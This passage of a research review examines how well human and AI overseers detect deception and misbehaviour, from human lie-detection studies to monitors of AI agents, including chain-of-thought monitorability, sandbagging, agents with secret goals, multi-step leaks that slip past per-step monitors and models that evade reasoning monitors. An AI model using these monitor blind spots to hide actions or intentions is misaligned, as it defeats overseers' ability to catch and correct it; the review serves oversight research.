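| Speaker makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

In a survey of 58 countries, people in 51 of them named a liar's gaze more often than any other sign. But eye contact influenced actual judgements less than most other cues did, so people evidently don't know which cues they use.

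Cue use and cue validity correlated at 0.59 across the 57 cues with figures for both. The correlation was 0.72 in 25 groups of speakers for whom researchers had measured both. These results are relevant to matching, but they compare cues one at a time, whereas G compares two weighted sums. Judges mostly relied on the right cues but too heavily, with an average strength of 0.25 for cue use against 0.09 for validity. Apparent competence is the most obvious exception, though its validity figure comes from only 90 speakers.

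Hartwig and Bond then put averages from the literature into the lens equation, leaving out its second term:

0.21 = 0.36 (Re) × 0.63 (Rs) × 0.93 (G)

Re is by far the lowest of the three. It averaged 0.80 in the published version of Karelaia and Hogarth's collection of lens studies on other subjects. A judge who used the coded behaviour perfectly would have an achievement of only 0.36, and would be right roughly 65% of the time if half the statements were lies. Hartwig and Bond used only estimates of Re that corrected for the number of cues. Studies with many cues had no higher Re than studies with few, so measuring more behaviour of the same kind doesn't seem to help. Hartwig and Bond conclude that the main problem is weak cues, and that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would improve accuracy more than teaching judges what to look for.

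The value of G is much less certain than that of Re. Nobody had measured G, so Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing achievement by the other two terms, which came from different sets of studies. This assumes that C, the correlation between the two remainders, is 0. In a footnote, they try values of C from 0.02 to 0.06, which lower G to between 0.86 and 0.73. In Karelaia and Hogarth's studies, C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves, as people do when they listen for lies. With that value, G would be about 0.5.

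The achievement figure of 0.21 is also higher than a single yes-or-no judgement would give. If someone flags 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, their judgements have a correlation of about 0.09 with the truth. Bond and DePaulo's figure is higher because they scaled the difference by the spread between judges, each of whom had usually judged several statements. The correlation of 0.72 doesn't depend on any of this, and it is stronger evidence that people's matching is fairly good than the 0.93 is.

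Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, objects that the lens model treats cues as independent when they come in clusters. Someone who seems confident usually seems friendly and fluent too. This objection applies more to the comparisons of single cues than to the equation, because a regression accounts for overlap between cues. More importantly for oversight, Levine distinguishes cues, which can be counted or measured, from content, which is the meaning of a statement. A researcher can count the details in a statement, but the count doesn't show whether the details make sense or fit the known facts. Understanding content often requires background knowledge. An outsider who reads that judges scored 36% in a lie-detection experiment would think only that they did poorly, but someone who knows that the usual average is 54% would wonder whether the report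 is true.

Hartwig and Bond's low Re therefore reflects how people behave while they lie. It doesn't limit how accurately a judge could detect lies by checking statements against the facts.

### Giving judges the background

In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) tested whether context helps people detect lies. Some judges saw only a person's statement, while others also received background information, such as a description of what people normally do in the situation or the preliminary report on a crime that a suspect was denying. Masip and Herrero, in *New Approaches in Deception Detection II*, count eight experiments and give the averages, from which d′ and c can be calculated.

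| | Lies recognised | Truths recognised | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 52% | 63% | 57% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Statement and context | 75% | 74% | 75% | 1.32 | −0.02 |

The judges with context caught more lies and wrongly doubted fewer truths, and their d′ more than tripled, so they had not simply become more suspicious. According to a passage from the paper in Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), an article from a company that trains interrogators, all but one of the studies varied only the contextual information. The speakers' behaviour in those studies was therefore the same in both conditions, so the improvement must have come from what the judges knew.

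The paper divides useful context into three kinds. The first is knowledge that contradicts a statement. The second is knowledge of what is normal for this person, for people in general or under the laws of physics, which a statement may depart from. The third is a revealing fact about the particular case, such as the fact that money regularly disappears from a company except when one employee is on holiday.

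These percentages don't show which lens component improved. Re almost certainly rose, because the judges could now compare each statement with relevant facts, but G and Rs could have moved in either direction. The 75% also reflects context that the experimenters chose to be helpful, so an overseer who receives ten thousand lines of log can't expect the same benefit. Later work also found that context helps. In *Beyond 50%* (2024), for example, contextual and coaching information substantially improved adults' ability to detect children's lies.

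Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, tested what people do with an almost perfect context cue. They asked 32 students to describe a school course they had loved or hated, and let them choose whether to lie. Half were told that they could leave at once if they lied but would have to stare at a clock for another 15 minutes if they told the truth. For the other half, the incentives were reversed. Every student chose the option that let them leave. Different groups of judges then watched different parts of the recordings.

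| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Silent video of the speaker | 51% |
| The instructions about the clock | 97% |
| The instructions, then silent video of the speaker | 76% |
| The instructions, then the speaker with sound | 99% |

The instructions alone were enough to decide every case, so Re was as high as it could be in both the second and third conditions. The drop from 97% to 76% must therefore have come from the judges letting a worthless cue override an excellent one. With sound, the extra material did not lower accuracy, probably because the judges could hear what each speaker said about the course and compare it with the instructions. Cues this good are rare outside a laboratory, but the experiment shows that more context can lower accuracy even when judges have the fact that decides the case.

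An interviewer can also use context to draw out better cues. Masip and Herrero describe a technique in which the interviewer withholds the evidence until the suspect has given a full account. Suppose a wallet was stolen from a briefcase that has the suspect's fingerprints on it. An innocent suspect tends to mention having touched the briefcase, while a guilty one tends to leave this out, which contradicts the fingerprints. In one experiment, observers who watched interviews that used the technique were right 62% of the time, compared with 43% when the interviewer had revealed the evidence at the start. In another, police recruits questioned 82 suspects in a mock crime. Recruits trained in the technique were right 85% of the time, compared with 56% for those without the training.

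Two parts of the lens model, Re and G, probably improved in the second experiment. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when a trained recruit questioned them, which raises Re. The trained recruits also treated contradictions as signs of lying, while the untrained recruits' tendency to do so was too weak to be significant. This difference in cue use would raise G.

People also recall discovering real lies mostly through context. In a 2002 study by Park and colleagues, summarised by Masip and Herrero, 202 people recalled a lie they had discovered and explained how they found out. They mostly mentioned what other people had told them, physical evidence and confessions, and rarely the liar's behaviour. When Masip and Herrero put similar questions to police officers and members of the public, both groups said that behaviour gives liars away, but described lies they had caught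 through contextual information. However, this method only covers lies that were discovered, so it can't show how often lies went unnoticed, or how often someone correctly distrusted a liar's manner but never had the suspicion confirmed.

### Brief samples and long acquaintance

Other research suggests that people need very little information to judge well. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results from studies in which people watched less than five minutes of someone's behaviour and predicted an outcome. The average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.39. People who watched less than half a minute did about as well as those who watched four or five minutes.

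This is compatible with the findings of Blair and colleagues. Four more minutes of a person talking mostly repeat the cues of the first half-minute, so Re hardly changes, but a fact about the situation is a new kind of cue. For an overseer, the length of a record therefore matters less than whether it contains something the shorter version lacked. However, the comparison of lengths compares different studies, so differences in what people were judging could have hidden an effect of time.

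David Funder's *On the Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (1995) explains when longer acquaintance should help by breaking an accurate judgement into four steps. The person must do something relevant to the trait, and the judge must be able to observe it, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Funder treats accuracy as the product of the four, so the judgement fails if any step does. If each step works 80% as well as it could, accuracy is only 41% of the maximum.

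The first two steps largely determine Re in the lens model, and the last two affect G and Rs. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an agent hides its mistakes. If the agent makes no mistakes in a hundred tasks, even complete logs will contain no relevant behaviour. If it makes one, the overseer still has to find the relevant behaviour and understand it. Funder argues that acquaintance helps because it gives a judge more chances to see relevant behaviour in different situations. The small improvement, nearly four percentage points, among judges who had seen a speaker before fits this, because a brief earlier sighting would seldom show how that person lies. But Funder's model concerns stable traits, so it applies better to judging an agent's tendencies than to judging whether a particular message is false.

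### From human liars to AI agents

An overseer can't see an agent's face or hear its voice, but this probably matters very little. People detect lies about as well from transcripts as from full recordings, and silent video is close to useless.

The validity of the verbal cues may not carry over to language models. Psychologists explain these cues by the demands of lying. Someone inventing an event has no memory of it to draw on, and tends to give fewer details and a less coherent story. A language model can write a detailed and orderly account of something it never did, and training can make its true and false reports sound equally confident. Re for the wording of an agent's report could therefore be lower than the 0.36 for human behaviour, or higher if false reports consistently have some feature that human lies lack.

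Human overseers will probably judge AI agents by the same cues they use to judge people. If they take apparent competence as a sign of honesty, they will trust an agent that writes well. In the human studies, the cues people relied on matched the actual signs of lying fairly well, but that may come from a lifetime of dealing with people, and there is no reason to expect the same match when the writer is an AI. An AI monitor may have the same weakness if it learned what lying looks like from human texts.

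The benefit of checking statements against facts should carry over best to AI oversight. Agents often leave a log of every command, which is far more evidence than most people have when they suspect a lie. The log or the bank's own record can show whether a claim such as "all three friends have been repaid" is true, so Re could be close to 1. This requires a complete record, and it works for claims about actions but not intentions, because a log contains no comparable fact about what the agent intended.

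Knowledge of what is normal will transfer less well to AI agents. When a person does something strange, that is some evidence that the person has something to hide. But agents sometimes make errors that no competent person would make, so an overseer who applies human norms will suspect harmless mistakes. The overseer would have to learn what is normal for agents, and that could change with each new model.

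Withholding evidence works on suspects because they don't know what the interviewer has. An agent that can still read its own log knows what the log contains, so the technique may fail. But investigators can rerun an agent, unlike a human suspect, from the same point with altered evidence, as Anthropic did after the break-ins.

These accuracy figures need careful interpretation because about half the statements in the experiments were lies, and the experimenters knew which ones. Serious misbehaviour by agents is much rarer. If 1 case in 100 were bad, an overseer as accurate as Blair and colleagues' judges who had context would raise about 34 false alarms for every bad case it caught. An overseer as accurate as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's collection would raise about 80.

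## What does the full trajectory add to a single action or output?

An overseer can check an agent's claims against the facts only if it finds the relevant facts. Someone who gives an agent a programming task can read the finished code, look at the results of automated tests, and rerun the code with other inputs. In experiments, people often leave most of this evidence unused.

### People checking finished code

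In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to produce six short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed in two, and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied.

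Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In the first three tasks, they were almost as confident when they missed a silent defect (an average of 4.12 on a five-point scale) as when they fixed it (4.30). Over the whole study, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. The paper doesn't report confidence separately for correct code and visible failures. It also doesn't report a false-alarm rate for correct code, so d′ can't be calculated.

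The automatic checks passed both the correct code and the silently defective code, so a pass could not help participants tell them apart. One participant relied on it anyway, explaining that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Most participants checked further, but often in ways that could not have exposed the defect.

One task was to work out what each member of a gym owed. The code should have added approved charges, subtracted refunds and ignored cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds as well. A participant who tested it with a cancelled charge would have seen the right answer. A charge of $50 followed by a refund of $50 would have exposed the fault, because the total should be zero and the code would have returned $50. Tests that correct and faulty code would both pass provide no information about which one the participant has, however many are run.

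Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened to each silent defect:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but failed to fix it | 4 |
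| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced a result that exposed the defect. Only five misses came from misreading the evidence. People who run tests create their own cues, and these participants mostly created cues with no validity. In a lens study that listed only the test results as cues, Re (how well the cues predict the correct judgment) would be low. Re would be high if the study instead coded the relevant features of the code, because the defect was visible there. The misses would then appear as low matching between how participants weighted the cues and how well each cue predicted the defect.

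Detection also varied greatly between tasks. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that failed when one class began at the exact minute another ended. Average confidence was high on both tasks, at 4.50 and 4.08. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners.

After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had worked. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They ran extra checks just as often as before, but recognised the defect more often. This improvement seems to contradict Karelaia and Hogarth, who found no evidence that telling people the outcomes improves their judgement, though practice could also explain it. A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight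 after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

A failed check with a comment raised predictability, and people used it. When defects were silent, the material contained enough evidence, but people didn't extract it.

### A clearer view of the agent's steps

A procedural trace shows the overseer the steps an agent reports taking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how people use such traces. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser, and its trace includes a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

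In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace on screen. The agent and its user got a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, although only two had been added. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

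The second study tested three kinds of summary of finished runs, with the full trace still available. A flowchart showed the sequence of steps, a "citation" summary linked a written justification to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
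| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The tasks differed between the summaries, and participants made only about 35 judgements with each, so these differences could be due to the tasks. The participants' written explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent had approached the task reasonably. An agent with a sensible plan can still make an error at any step, and a flowchart emphasizes the plan while showing very little of the execution. But participants also had trouble judging an answer when the summary separated it from the steps that led to it.

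In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Coloured symbols marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking a symbol took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important parts highlighted. Twelve new participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong.

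| | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence (1–7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. Counts worked out from the published figures suggest that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display only reduced the number of correct answers they rejected, from two to none.

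The new display probably didn't change predictability, because it only rearranged evidence that was already in the ordinary trace. The rearrangement explains the gain in speed, since participants spent less time searching, although the interval for that effect includes zero. It also helps explain why accuracy hardly changed. The researchers prepared the symbols by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. A row of green ticks is easy to take in and looks like the result of an independent check, which may be why confidence rose.

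Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to settle, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. They worried about better sources the agent had never opened, which a list of actions doesn't show. The experiment may understate the difference between the displays, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves.

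None of the three studies had a group that saw only the final answer, so they don't measure what a trace adds. They show, however, that people with a full trace still miss many errors.

### Harm in one action and harm across several

An overseer can recognise some harmful actions without seeing the full trajectory. For example, if an agent switches off a computer's firewall, the overseer can judge the command knowing only what the user asked for.

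Other harmful actions take only one command, but the command's text doesn't show the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems. In 31 of them, the agent's approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits anything in the script. Seeing the agent's earlier steps would help an overseer here only if those steps included the script's contents. In 80 of the reports, users had set the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

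A sequence of actions can also be harmful when no single action is. *SafetyDrift* (2026) formally defines this case as one where every action passes as safe given its immediate context, but the whole sequence violates a safety rule. For example, reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but together they cause a leak if the document contains passwords and the email includes them.

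*SafetyDrift* concludes that a monitor judging each step separately cannot detect such harm. This is slightly too strong, because such a monitor can flag every step that might be the start of a leak. Suppose an agent reads documents containing passwords in 100 sessions and emails the passwords to an outsider in five of them. A monitor that sees only the reading must flag all 100 sessions or miss all five leaks, while one that sees both steps can flag just the five. For this kind of harm, the trajectory raises predictability if the overseer compares the steps. A researcher who listed "read passwords" and "sent an email" as separate cues would miss part of this gain, as with the bank record and the agent's report.

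Sometimes even the whole sequence of actions is ambiguous. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that creates a folder and copies the user's photographs into it. This could be a backup or preparation for theft. A monitor that saw only the commands judged it harmless. It lacked the purpose of the copying, which more commands of the same kind would not have revealed.

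### Verdicts on steps and verdicts on whole runs

Tian and colleagues also compared two ways for an AI monitor to read the same run. Their agents, built on nine models, received 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or leaking private data. Step-by-step monitors judged the agent's behaviour as the run progressed, and a single flag at any point counted as detection. A two-stage monitor first summarised the individual interactions, then combined the summaries into a report on the whole run.

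When the step-by-step monitors could also read the agent's reasoning, they detected 77% of the harmful tasks on average. Most did worse without it. The two-stage method improved detection by up to 13%, and the gain was larger when the monitor was Claude 4 Sonnet than when it was the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both methods covered the same run, so predictability was the same. If accuracy improved at all, it was because the monitor used the record differently.

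That remains uncertain because every task was harmful, so the two-stage monitor may just have been more likely to flag any task. Tian and colleagues wrote harmless versions of the tasks to test one agent, but they don't report monitor results for those versions.

False alarms matter particularly for step-by-step monitors, because they accumulate over a run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless 10-step runs and nearly half of harmless 66-step runs. A monitor that gives one verdict per run avoids this problem, but long records may cause it other problems.

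The same monitors did better when a single reply contained the harm. Tian and colleagues gave the agents another 52 harmful requests, such as writing a false news story, that mostly produced one self-contained answer. Across agents and monitors, hit rates ranged from 83% to 100% on these requests and from 58% to 87% on the computer tasks. The requests differed from the computer tasks in subject as well as form, so the number of steps is only one possible reason for the gap. These early results come from models that developers have since replaced.

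### Judging a run before it ends

An overseer who judges only the complete trajectory is too late to prevent harm. In *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 trajectories for testing monitors, the monitor must make a new decision at every step, based on the record so far. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), the monitor sees only steps that look innocent and must predict whether the agent will later do something unethical.

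*HINTBench* (2026) compares full and partial records directly. It cuts each unsafe trajectory just after the first risky action and mixes these with partial records of safe runs, 400 of each. It scores monitors by average F1, which combines the share of safe and unsafe cases a monitor finds with how often its labels are right. On this sample, a monitor that called everything safe would score 33.

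The best monitor had an F1 score of 80 on full trajectories but only 64 on the partial records. Models trained as safety filters mostly scored below 40. The partial records included the risky action but not what happened next. The later steps probably raised predictability, because they can show whether the action led to harm. But the best monitor also leaned strongly towards answering "safe" on partial records, so part of the drop may come from a stricter criterion for answering "unsafe" rather than from lower predictability. F1 doesn't separate the two.

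*ReplayRCA* tests whether an overseer can act on a partial record. Agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop and made honest mistakes, such as applying an outdated refund policy. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or declaration that the task was finished, an AI supervisor saw the run so far and the proposed action. Once per run, it could replace the agent's action with one of its own. The supervisor wasn't told that 62 of the 87 runs would fail.

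The researchers measured each intervention's effect by replaying the run. They restored the shop to its state just before the intervention, carried out the supervisor's action, and let the agent continue from there five times. They did the same with the agent's original action. The gain is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points. Four of the five supervisors also diagnosed the same failures afterwards, when they saw the complete run and knew it had failed.

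| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs (of 62) | Intervened in successful runs (of 25) | Gain on failing runs, live | Gain on failing runs, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 45.5 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 43.5 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 35.5 | 32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 32.9 | 37.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 30.6 | 45.2 |

If an intervention counts as a flag, the supervisors' hit rates were 95% to 100% and their false-alarm rates were 4% to 32%. They were very good at telling failing runs from successful ones, but much worse at choosing the right moment and the right correction. As a result, their interventions rescued fewer than half of the failing runs, which a study that recorded only flags would not have shown.

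Only one supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, clearly did better with the complete record, by 14.5 points over its live result. The differences for the other three were small enough to be chance. Sol probably used the partial record poorly when live, because Gemini gained 45.5 points from the same partial runs. Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, such as a document or an order. The agent still had to make the later decision and could repeat its mistake. The live supervisor also had fewer points at which to intervene, but 90% of Sol's diagnoses afterwards named a point where it could have acted live.

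The failing runs all came from three weaker agents, while most of the successful ones came from a stronger agent, so a supervisor might have recognised the agent's style instead of the mistake. The researchers tested this with extra successful runs by the weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker agents' successes and 18% of the stronger agent's. If they had simply distrusted the weaker agents, the weaker agents would have had the higher rate.

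No supervisor in *ReplayRCA* saw an action without the steps before it, so the experiment doesn't measure what those steps added. The researchers also chose runs with stable outcomes, meaning that the agent nearly always failed again, or succeeded again, when restarted. This may make failure easier to recognise than it is in ordinary work.

### What the tool-call log leaves out

The operating system can record what an agent's tool-call log leaves out by noting each time a program opens a file, starts another program or contacts a network address. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of record for 4,047 sessions. In some sessions, an attacker had tampered with the agent's tools or planted instructions in a file or web page, or the user had asked for something harmful.

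The researchers tested ten detectors, including statistical classifiers and language models, on the agent-level record alone, the operating-system record alone, and both together. The agent-level record consisted of the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC for each of five kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Agent-level record | Operating-system record | Both |
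|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking data silently through a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading passwords directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Running injected commands | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Planting false references in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

When a compromised tool leaked data in the background, the transcript contained no trace of the leak, and detectors using it did little better than guessing. Detectors using the operating-system record caught the same attack almost perfectly. False references were easier to detect from the transcript than from the operating-system record, because they changed what the agent read and wrote without making the computer do anything unusual. Neither record alone was enough to detect manipulated preferences well, but combining them worked considerably better.

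This is the best evidence in any of these studies that extra context raised predictability. The statistical classifiers were trained on one set of sessions and tested on others, so overfitting can't explain the improvement, and their accuracy is roughly equivalent to Re. However, the classifiers used only counts and similar measures from each record, so an overseer who understood the transcript might get more from it.

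The detectors usually did better with both records than with one. All ten did best with both when tested on the kinds of attack they were trained on, but only seven did on families of attack missing from the training data. XGBoost, a standard statistical classifier, improved from 0.75 with the operating-system record to 0.85 with both. But the highest score on unfamiliar attacks, 0.92, came from a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the operating-system record alone. Adding the agent-level record made that model worse. An overseer facing a new attack may be misled by cues that were useful against old ones.

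Changing the agent caused a similar problem. The researchers had trained the detectors on sessions from Claude Code, then tested four of them on a different agent program. Three still had an AUROC above 0.75, but the fourth fell to 0.66 because it relied on the number of temporary files. Every Claude Code session produced such files, but more than half of the new agent's sessions produced none.

The truth labels may also favour the detectors. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the attack's effect appeared in one of the two records, so an attack that left no sign in either could not count as a miss. When they also counted sessions where the planted material was present but the agent never used it, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.18. They name three kinds of attack that neither record can reveal, which an overseer would need other sensors to detect.

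## What does the agent's own account of its work add?

A record of commands, files and network traffic can show that an agent paid Ben twice without showing why. The agent's own words might explain it. An overseer may have the reasoning the agent wrote while it worked, a procedural trace it wrote for whoever checks the work, or its answers to questions. After the duplicate payment, the agent might write "I've paid Ben twice" in its reasoning, state in its trace that it checked every payment against the bank's list, and answer "No" if the overseer asks whether it paid anyone twice.

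OpenAI says it avoids strong training pressure on its models' reasoning, so training is less likely to make that reasoning pleasing to readers. A trace or an answer, by contrast, is meant for a reader, who may then accept or reject the work.

### Reasoning alone, actions alone, or everything

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, of how well an AI monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or all of the model's messages. There are three types of evaluation:

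- **Intervention evaluations** change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether its answers change. The monitor has to detect the hint's influence.
- **Process evaluations** use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
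- **Outcome-property evaluations** use behaviour that researchers can measure directly, such as writing code that cheats a test. The monitor has to predict whether the model did it.

Intervention evaluations can't label each answer as influenced or not. Suppose a model chooses a particular answer in 6 of 30 attempts without a hint and in 24 of 30 with one. The hint accounts for about 18 of the 24 answers, but nobody can tell which 18. The scoring is therefore based on a monitor finding the hint's influence in only three quarters of the 24.

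OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the true positive rate (the share of bad cases the monitor flags) times the true negative rate (the share of good cases it passes). A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. By contrast, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores intervention tests by the true positive rate alone, so a monitor that flagged everything would get full marks.

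However, g-mean² still depends on the monitor's criterion. Overseer A, who flagged 62% of bad cases and 2% of good ones, would score 0.61. Overseer B, who flagged 80% and 20%, would score 0.64, although A was better at telling the cases apart. If A relaxed the criterion enough to catch 80% of bad cases too, A would score 0.75. A difference in g-mean² between two context conditions can therefore reflect a change in how readily the monitor flags cases.

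In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned longer were easier to monitor. More capable monitors also did better. In a test with o4-mini as the agent, monitors improved faster with extra effort when they could read the agent's reasoning.

Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Interactive Monitoring*. They had five agents carry out ten tasks involving email, banking, travel and files. In half of the runs, the agent also had a secret goal outside the user's request. Two AI judges then scored how suspicious each finished run looked. The table gives the judges' AUROC when no monitor had intervened.

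| What the judge saw | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning only | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Seeing the agent's reasoning made a large difference, and adding its actions made almost none. The uncertainty is wide because there were only ten tasks, and GPT-5.5's 95% interval for actions alone runs from 0.52 to 0.85. The labels also favour reasoning, because a run counted as bad if the researchers had assigned the agent a secret goal, even if the agent never acted on it. When the agent didn't pursue the goal, only its reasoning could reveal it. The comparison therefore shows that reasoning helps predict what an agent has in mind, but it might help less in predicting what the agent did.

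### When the reasoning omits the cause

Monitors did very badly on one of OpenAI's tests, which uses a collection of moral judgements called Scruples to study sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain the result, but a model might change its verdict to match the user's and then write only arguments for the new verdict. A monitor would then see a coherent case that doesn't mention the user's wishes. The researchers know that the user's opinion mattered because they can compare the model's answers with and without it, which a monitor reading one run can't do.

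Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, distinguish two reasons why a monitor might learn nothing from the agent's reasoning. The reasoning may leave out the relevant information, which they call a failure of faithfulness, or include it in a form the monitor can't understand, which they call a failure of legibility. In lens terms, missing information lowers predictability, and a more capable monitor can't restore it. Illegible information is more likely to appear as poor matching, which a better monitor might improve.

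An agent's reasoning can be useful even when it leaves out steps. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that can supply that fact can still follow the reasoning. Similarly, an overseer of the bank transfers can do without every sum, as long as the agent mentions that it noticed the duplicate.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates that a model's reasoning can leave out what matters even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. This agrees with the information bound of Anwar and colleagues, under which reasoning can shape an output without containing the fact the monitor needs.

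Sometimes a model's reasoning seems to omit an influence that never existed. In intervention evaluations, a hint with no real effect will still appear to have a positive effect about half the time, because the model's answers vary by chance. If researchers keep those cases, they penalise the monitor for failing to find something that isn't there. For example, in OpenAI's test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, the model seemed to become harder to monitor late in one training run. Guan and colleagues concluded that it had mostly stopped sandbagging and that the remaining "effects" were noise.

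They now split the attempts at each problem at random, using 60% to decide whether the intervention had a real effect and 40% to score the monitor, so that a lucky result in the first part can't inflate the monitor's score. Under the new rule, too few valid cases remained to report a score from about step 600 of that training run onwards.

### Measurements on newer models

OpenAI has released most of the evaluations and promised to publish results for its future reasoning models. Other researchers have begun to use the released evaluations. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma model, was about as easy to monitor as Gemma, although it wrote less reasoning. The researchers got no result from the only outcome-property test in the release because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. This problem will become more common as models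 behave better, because a hit rate can't be calculated without some cases of misbehavior.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, are less reassuring. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though the finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. Astra was also less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. According to the news site Forkast, monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while Astra's reasoning was more opaque. If so, reasoning adds less to an overseer's accuracy for Astra than it did for Sol, and the strong results from 2025 may not hold for the newest models.

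*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tested whether models with more control over what they write in their reasoning are harder to monitor. It used 12 models and six of OpenAI's evaluations, and measured control by how well the models followed instructions to add something to their reasoning, change its style or leave something out. The relationship between control and monitorability varied with the instruction and the evaluation, so a developer can't simply measure control instead of testing monitors directly.

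### Reports written for the overseer

A procedural trace may look like reasoning, but nothing ensures that the agent took the steps it lists. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such reports affect AI overseers, using 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommends either Le Sel, which meets all three requirements, or Chateau West, which is too expensive. The overseer sees the candidates, seven review excerpts and the recommendation, and must accept or reject it. One excerpt complains about an $80 "substandard meal" at Chateau West.

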